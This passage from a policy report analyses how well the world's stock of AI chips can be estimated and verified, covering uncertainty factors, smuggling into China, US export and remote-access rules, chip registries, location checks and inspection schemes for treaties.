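Comparisons with other years are difficult too. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives 280 exaflops for all computing power in 2024, including ordinary servers, measured in 32-bit arithmetic. No fixed factor converts that to the new figure, because AI chips gain far more speed from lower-precision arithmetic than ordinary processors do. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) cites a vice minister of industry for the total at the end of March 2026. If his ministry uses the same definition as the data agency, the total grew by 18% in three months, or about 295,000 H100e, more than twice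 what Huawei shipped in the previous quarter.

The official figure is therefore compatible with 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e inside China, but it does little to narrow that range. It can't be used to check the larger total of 2.8 million, because a survey of Chinese facilities would not include chips rented in Malaysia.

### The layers side by side

The factory and power rows below show how much the results change under different assumptions. The sales and site-power rows are approximate 90% ranges, and the smuggling and worldwide data center rows come from published 90% intervals.

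| Layer | Quantity measured | Uncertainty factor | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication at TSMC | Nvidia packages made in a year | 1.5 | Yield and mix of products |
| Fabrication in China | Ascends made in a year | 3 | Yield and stocks of foreign memory |
| Accelerators: sales | H100e sold worldwide | 1.5 | Average prices and mix of products |
| Accelerators: ownership | Nvidia chips of one large owner | 1.5 | The owner's share of Nvidia's revenue |
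| Accelerators: smuggling | H100e smuggled into China | 5.5 | Unknown share of smuggling detected |
| Data centers: one site | IT power | 2.4 | Heat removed by each cooling unit |
| Data centers: worldwide | H100e at all sites | 2.6 | Sites missing from the list |
| Power: capacity | H100e at a site of known power, with Nvidia chips | 2.2 | Chip generation |
| Power: use | Operations by known chips in 8-bit training | 1.7 | Utilization |

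The most precise methods follow chips from large, listed companies to large, known buyers. China is a hard case because most of its compute did not arrive that way. Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD make up only 16% of ChinaTalk's total.

An estimate often has to multiply results from two rows. If the only evidence for an American site is a satellite image, for instance, both its power and its chips are uncertain, by factors of 2.4 and 2.2. Multiplying the factors gives 5.3, which again assumes that both errors point the same way. For independent errors, the rule for sums applies to the logarithms of the factors:

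**combined factor = e^√((ln factor 1)² + (ln factor 2)²)**

This gives a combined factor of about 3.2. The larger factor contributes most to the result, so improving the least certain estimate first helps most. Halving the power estimate's uncertainty on the logarithmic scale would lower the combined factor to about 2.5. Adding an estimate from another layer helps only if its errors have a different source.

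### Estimates that share data

Epoch AI's estimates of sales, components, owners and data centers agree well, largely because the last three depend on the sales estimates by You and colleagues. *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) builds directly on those sales estimates, and Epoch AI warns that any error in them carries over into the component model. For data centers, Epoch AI relies on the sales total for its coverage figure and often on the ownership data for the type of chip at a site.

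Suppose the sales model counted 20% too many chips throughout, so that the true stock at the end of 2025 was 16.7 million H100e instead of 20 million. Each owner's estimated holdings would also be about 20% too high, but their shares would look right. The component model would show the four US designers using 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 when they had used about 73%, and an understated leftover supply would hide the difference. The data center list would seem to cover 46% of the world's compute when it covered 55%. The four estimates would still agree with one another even though all of them were wrong.

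A large undercount of chips would be easier to catch. If the designers had made 20% more chips than the sales model estimates, they would have needed 104% of TSMC's packaging capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this kind of cross-check among the model's purposes. The check works because the capacity figure comes from outside analysts. It can't catch an overcount, because factories could have had idle capacity.

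Other outside evidence includes Nvidia's disclosure of how many GPUs it had shipped, Amazon's disclosure for Trainium2, and permits that state a building's cooling capacity. One such number confirms an estimate better than several other estimates that share a source. For example, Amazon's disclosure revealed an overcount of Trainium2 chips that comparisons among Epoch AI's own models had missed.

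The China estimates overlap in the same way. About 1.16 million of ChinaTalk's 2.84 million H100e come from Epoch AI's data on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both draw on CNAS's work to estimate smuggling, so their medians of 452,000 and 660,000 H100e rest partly on the same newspaper reports. Customs records, the official Chinese total and Corvino's workloads provide separate evidence, but they are the hardest to interpret.

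### How large an unexplained gap can be

When the layers disagree, the difference might be an error or it might be hidden compute. For the whole world, the balance is:

**unexplained chips = chips made − inventory − losses − retirements − chips located**

Nuclear inspectors use a similar equation. At a plant that handles plutonium, they add receipts to the opening stock, then subtract shipments and the measured closing stock. The result, called material unaccounted for, is almost never zero because every measurement has some error, so inspectors check whether it is larger than measurement error could explain.

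They also compare the measurement error with a fixed amount, because a percentage alone would be misleading. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material with which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, and sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

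One percent of the AI chip stock at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100e, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about six days at 50% utilization. Governments have not agreed on a significant quantity for compute, but one can be derived from a training threshold. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days at the same utilization takes about 13,000 H100e. By that standard, a 1% gap is about 15 significant quantities. The gap also grows with the stock, and 1% had reached about 310,000 H100e by mid-2026.

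Public estimates are far too inaccurate to reveal such a gap. Suppose an inspector wants a 95% chance of detecting missing chips and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If errors are normally distributed, the gap must be about 3.3 times the standard error, which is also the full width of a 90% interval. A world total of 20 million H100e with an uncertainty factor of 1.5 has a 90% interval of about 16 to 24 million. Even with a perfect list of every chip's location, the inspector could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 million H100e or more. Detecting a gap of 200,000 would require a total accurate to within 0.5%, and detecting one of 13,000 would require accuracy to within about 0.03%.

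The comparison with plutonium fails in two ways. First, physics sets the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon, while the compute needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve, so a "significant quantity" of compute would need regular revision. Second, chips are easier to account for because an inspector can count them, like sealed fuel assemblies at a reactor, while plutonium in solution has to be measured. A 1% shortfall in a complete register of individual chips would mean that 1% of the chips were missing, but the same shortfall in an estimate based on revenue or megawatts could just as well come from a wrong price.

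China's figures contain a gap of about this size. ChinaTalk counts 1.82 million H100e inside the country and the official figure converts to 1.61 million, a difference of 210,000, or 1% of the world's stock. That difference is too small to indicate a hidden cluster, because the range for chips inside China is 1.3 million H100e wide, more than six times the gap, even if all the errors are independent.

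## What regulators can observe at each layer

What observers can learn about a layer depends on their legal powers. A regulator with authority over the companies involved can demand their records and send inspectors, while a rival state has to rely on published accounts, satellites and its intelligence services. The US government, for example, could ask Nvidia how many chips it sold, whereas Epoch AI has to estimate the number from Nvidia's revenue and an assumed average price.

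### Five tests for a friendly regulator

The table ranks the layers from easiest to hardest for the United States and its allies to observe. Accelerators appear twice because a chip's first delivery leaves much better records than its later resale or rental.

| Layer | Who would report | Existing records | Jurisdiction | Timeliness | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerators: first delivery | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Orders, invoices, serial numbers | United States | Monthly or faster | Compare with factory records |
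| 2. Fabrication | TSMC and three memory makers | Output and yield of each batch | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | 8 to 10 weeks before sale | Inspect factories, compare with orders |
| 3. Data centers | Five companies for 71% of compute, dozens for the rest | Equipment lists, permits | Wherever the site is | Months | Count the chips |
| 4. Electrical power | Utilities and site operators | Meter readings, grid contracts | Local and national | Hourly to yearly | Test the meters |
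| 5. Accelerators: resale and rental | Many distributors and cloud companies | Contracts, customs forms | Many countries | Sometimes years late | Audits, location checks, informants |

First deliveries rank highest because a few US companies hold complete records of models, quantities and buyers. Fabrication ranks second. It involves just as few companies and its records exist earlier, but most of the factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, and a factory's records don't show where the finished chip ends up. A Taiwanese regulator might reasonably rank fabrication first. The two sets of records work best together, since TSMC's packaging records would reveal underreporting by a chip designer.

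An inspector can count the chips in a data center, but there are hundreds of large sites, and an operator can move chips after the inspector leaves. Power meters are accurate and fast, but they don't show which chips a site has, so even an exact reading leaves the site's capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e) uncertain by a factor of about 2. Power metering would rank higher if the aim were to measure how much the chips are used, which sales records don't show.

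Regulators have the least visibility into resale and rental by almost every measure. Smugglers falsify records, and authorities discover cases late. Two US senators want to double the five-year limit for prosecuting export violations because Chinese smuggling operations often take longer than that to uncover and prosecute, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*.

### What a rival state sees

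For the United States looking at China, data centers move to the top of the ranking because satellites can observe them without anyone's permission. Power comes second, since substations and generators are visible too. Fabrication is third, and smuggling remains last. First deliveries fall to fourth because Huawei doesn't publish its shipments, and estimates of its 2025 output differ by a factor of 4.

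Fabrication in China is also becoming harder to observe. Huawei's foreign dies and memory came from TSMC and Samsung, so allied governments could trace them through those companies' records. They can't do this for chips that use Chinese memory instead.

China has a much better view of AI compute in the United States than the United States has of China's. Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts and many US counties publish permits, so a Chinese analyst can repeat Epoch AI's calculations and estimate world sales to within a factor of about 1.5. The United States would therefore probably learn more from mutual inspections than China would, which gives China less reason to agree to them.

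A bill in Congress, the China AI Power Report Act, would require an official assessment of China's chips, factories, data centers and computing capacity every year for three years. A House committee approved the House version 47–0 in January 2026, and two senators introduced a Senate version in August.

### What exporters have to report

Export licensing gives US officials access to numbers that outside researchers have to estimate. The H200 rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets officials consider sales to China case by case, where they previously started from a presumption of refusal. An exporter must state how many of the chips it has shipped within the United States, and certify that:

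- the sales will not delay any US order for its advanced chips;
- they will not divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users;
- China and Macau will together receive at most half as many of the chips as US customers;
- a US laboratory with no stake in the deal will test samples before export;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorized remote users.

The exporter also has to list any remote users with headquarters or parent companies in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

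Officials can check the 50% limit from Nvidia's sales records alone. The promise about foundry capacity is much harder to check, because it concerns chips that TSMC would otherwise have made. It also leaves out memory, which was the tighter limit on production by the end of 2025. The 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock then contain as much memory as about 340,000 B300s. The promise about delays would cover this use of memory only if officials could show that a US customer waited longer as a result.

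Congress had considered a simpler requirement that chip companies serve US buyers first. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Congress dropped it from the fiscal 2026 defense act after Nvidia opposed it. The January rule now has little to apply to, because Nvidia says it has stopped selling licensed H200s (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

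The Biden administration had planned much broader licensing. Its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 required licenses worldwide for advanced chips, sorted countries into tiers and limited how many chips some of them could receive. Full enforcement would have given Washington a fairly complete record of where US-designed chips were abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

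The Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew an earlier, broader rule on November 19, 2026, when a narrower one took effect. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes new license requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Shipments to US-headquartered users in the first five countries need no license but require a monthly report giving the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity, the date, the destination, and the companies involved and their ultimate parents.

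Regulators can multiply quantity by TPP to calculate the computing power in each shipment, which they cannot do from customs codes. The licenses and monthly reports should cover nearly every lawful shipment of restricted chips to these countries, but they do not track the chips after delivery. Records like these would have shown the 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported, but not what happened to the 50,000 that Nvidia's inspections did not find.

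US regulations presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already expanded the checks for foundries and packaging companies. Under the November rule, a chip designer based in China, or with a Chinese parent, generally needs approved or authorized status before a foundry can treat its chips as unrestricted. Foundries have to check both the designer's location and its ultimate parent. That should make it harder for another company to do what Sophgo did for Huawei, although a well-hidden owner could still escape detection.

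### Who uses rented chips

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on the largest computing clusters as well as on large training runs. According to Ansari, the cluster requirement applied to those with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. At 8-bit ratings, reaching that computing threshold takes about 50,500 H100s, which draw about 73 megawatts of IT power. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version with quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A separate January 2024 proposal to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities was also unfinished by then.

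Ansari argues that the order at least showed that such reporting was practical to administer. It did not establish that the reports were accurate, because nobody tested the reporting on a company that wanted to hide something.

Export law has since brought back customer checks. The November 2026 rule requires a license when a company knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that gives more than 12 million TPP of computing access to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The rule covers data centers anywhere in the world. The threshold equals only about 760 H100s, 300 B200s or 200 B300s. The H100s would need about 1.1 megawatts, far too little for anyone to find the site from the air.

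Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data center checks its customers, and a refusal to provide them counts as a warning sign. The rule also covers chips already in place. Data centers that rent out this much to such companies have 90 days to obtain a license, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), so their deadline is February 17, 2027.

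These applications could provide a better figure for the amount of compute rented abroad, one of the weakest numbers in ChinaTalk's estimate for China. The bureau will soon have applications from the owners, except those who end their rentals or conceal them. Outsiders will learn the total only if the bureau publishes it.

Splitting work between providers is the obvious way around any threshold. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have been disguised as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Each provider's billing records would show only its own share. The November rule combines "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, but a company running unrelated jobs at several unconnected providers might stay below the limit at each.

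The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export and had asked Congress for the power to regulate such rentals, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already banned these rentals to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats that claim with open disbelief.

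The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by giving the bureau explicit authority. The House passed it 369–22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). The AI Overwatch Act, which also contains remote-access provisions, is closer to passing. If neither bill becomes law and a court rejects the bureau's reading, the new data on rentals could disappear along with the rule.

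### Registering and locating chips

A chip registry would list each AI chip with its owner and location, and owners would update the entry at every sale. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart rate such a registry as highly feasible within a year. If chips were registered at the factory, each one would have to be accounted for in a data center, in storage or on a list of retired and lost chips. Any chips missing from the worldwide count could then be listed by serial number instead of estimated statistically.

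Someone still has to check the entries, because a smuggler would leave a chip registered in Malaysia after sending it to China. One method uses the speed of light. A server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip answers with its private cryptographic key, and the server times the reply:

**greatest possible distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2**

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. It could be in Johor, but not in China, whose nearest point is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. A reply after 20 milliseconds allows a distance of up to 3,000 kilometers, so the chip could be in China, or it could be nearby on a slow network. The test can therefore show that a chip is not in China, but it can't prove that anyone smuggled it there. A chip that never replies may be in China or just switched off.

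Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough worldwide and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the private key, because anyone who extracted it could have a computer near Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips, including the H100, probably could not protect their keys from a determined government. This weakness matters less for commercial smugglers, who would have to break into thousands of chips one at a time.

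The Chip Security Act would put some form of chip tracking into US law. As of early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment, but Congress had not yet passed the package. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows three methods: facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill would also make chipmakers share credible information about diversion.

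These options differ greatly in strength, since a company's statement is just more self-reporting. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, so a smuggler could bring chips back in time for the visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound.

The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which applies only to chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. If the United States keeps receiving about 72% of AI compute, the act would track at most 28% of the compute sold. That coverage is reasonable for a law against smuggling, but it would not produce a worldwide registry.

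Informants could reveal some of what registries miss. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. More tips would expose a larger share of smuggling, but nobody would know how much larger, which might at first make Epoch AI's smuggling estimate harder to interpret.

### Inspecting a sample

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors examine a random sample of chips instead of all of them. As Ansari describes it, software built into each chip would regularly save a snapshot of the model in training and record its digital fingerprint. Inspectors would collect these records from the sampled chips and compare them with the developer's account of its training runs, using a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

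The number of chips to inspect follows from basic probability:

**chips to inspect = ln(1 − desired chance of detection) ÷ ln(1 − share of chips in the violation)**

If 1% of registered chips took part in an undeclared run, inspecting 230 chips would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the registry lists 100,000 chips or 10 million. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs 13,000 H100s. In a registry of 20 million chips, that is about one in 1,500, so inspectors would have to examine roughly 3,500 chips for the same 90% chance.

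This small number is encouraging, but it holds only if the sample comes from a complete list and the chips' records are genuine. Sampling greatly reduces the work of checking registered chips, but it can't find unregistered ones because they aren't on the list from which the sample is drawn.

### Electricity reporting

The European Union has the clearest reporting duty at the power layer. Its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for about 345 H100s, to report their energy use every year. The reports cover power and energy but not chip models, and the public sees only totals. A regulator could use the reports to list sites worth inspecting, though yearly reporting is slow for a stock of AI compute that more than doubles in that time.

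Even a 500-kilowatt threshold can miss a significant training run. According to Ansari, BLOOM's training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts.

An early attempt to collect similar data in the United States failed. In 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, ordered bitcoin miners to report their electricity use. It dropped the survey within weeks, after miners sued. The obstacle was legal authority, since utilities hold the same information.

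### How treaty proposals combine the layers

Scher and Thiergart compare two ways to locate the world's AI chips. In the first, countries would declare their data centers, register the chips inside and let inspectors verify a random sample. Cameras and perimeter checks would keep operators from moving chips between visits. This method needs no new technology, but it does require an unusual degree of access. In the second, chips would report their own locations, which would require fewer visits but at least two years of security work.

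Both approaches track chips rather than buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, few of which contain AI chips, while fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Methods for training one model across distant sites also make the size of any single building less important. Ansari reports that small companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and that in one run the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

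Scher and Thiergart think that searching for secret data centers may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. A site with 50,000 H100s would need about 73 megawatts of IT power, so their threshold fits the public satellite evidence better than the limit of 10,000 H100s in the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence.

The draft, by Scher and colleagues, draws on all four layers. It calls for mandatory reporting and inspections, tracking of new chips from the factory, and monitoring of power consumption to find undeclared sites. A council led by the United States and China would govern it, and inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and larger ones would be banned.

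The limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites only partly enforces these thresholds. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilization reach 10^22 operations in about a week, so an owner could exceed the approval threshold without breaking the chip limit. The limit does work against the forbidden runs, because reaching 10^24 would take two years. For smaller runs that need approval, regulators would have to rely on honesty or informants.

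Ansari's feasibility study rates 20 mechanisms on a scale with four levels. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Deployable now |
| Analysis of customs data | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection |
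| Customer identity checks | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Tamper-resistant location checks in hardware | Needs research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research |

The ratings are one author's judgment of published work. The rating for customer checks is already out of date, since the November rule makes these checks part of export law. Ansari concludes that treaties mostly need the least mature mechanisms. On-chip counters, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

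That conclusion applies more strongly to how chips are used than to how much computing capacity exists. A treaty that only counted chips could rely on registries and inspections, which Ansari rates as near-term or deployable. Limiting training would also require establishing what the chips were doing, and the mature tools for that are imprecise.

### Objections to tracking compute

Chipmakers have mainly argued that tracking may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster has an interest in the outcome, and Nvidia put nothing in writing, so his account alone would be weak evidence.

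According to Eastland, Nvidia announced at the end of November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits. This requirement largely answers the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it does not show that the software would still report correct locations if an owner tried to falsify them.

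Companies also worry about secrecy. Competitors with a list of Nvidia's deliveries would know who was expanding, and an inspector who repeated part of a training run could learn how a developer builds its models. Baker and colleagues would limit oversight to very large amounts of compute and use devices that confirm a claim without revealing the data behind it, though many of those devices don't exist yet. Secrecy is a much weaker objection to counting chips than to checking how they are used, because a count requires only the chips' model, quantity and location, which companies already disclose in confidence to customs and licensing officials.

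Tracking could also give governments too much power. Ansari relays warnings that oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry, and that countries which import chips will resist any system that lets the US government switch those chips off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Keeping measurement separate from control would also help, since a registry cannot disable chips. This separation is harder to guarantee with location software, because the company that can update it could later add a command to shut the chip down.

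Tens of millions of chips were sold before any of these systems existed, but their share of the total will shrink as the stock grows. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips that exist when tracking begins will make up 38% of the total a year later and 15% after two years. Five companies own most of the existing stock and could register it quickly. Scher and Thiergart also describe a secure processor that technicians could attach to older chips, which would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

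None of this helps with chips whose owners don't report them. A small unregistered fraction would not matter for export policy, but it could defeat a strict treaty for as long as the chips kept working.

Efficiency gains weaken the approach more gradually. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then after three years a run just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would produce a model that once took about 8 × 10^25. Developers can also train a large model, keep it private and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally.

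Regulators can change a compute threshold, but it isn't obvious whether they should raise or lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP as training runs grow, while efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Efficiency gains affect comparisons between countries less, because better algorithms usually spread and let everyone do more with the chips they have. A country with ten times as much compute would keep that advantage, even as the minimum compute needed for a dangerous model fell toward amounts too small for any registry to track.
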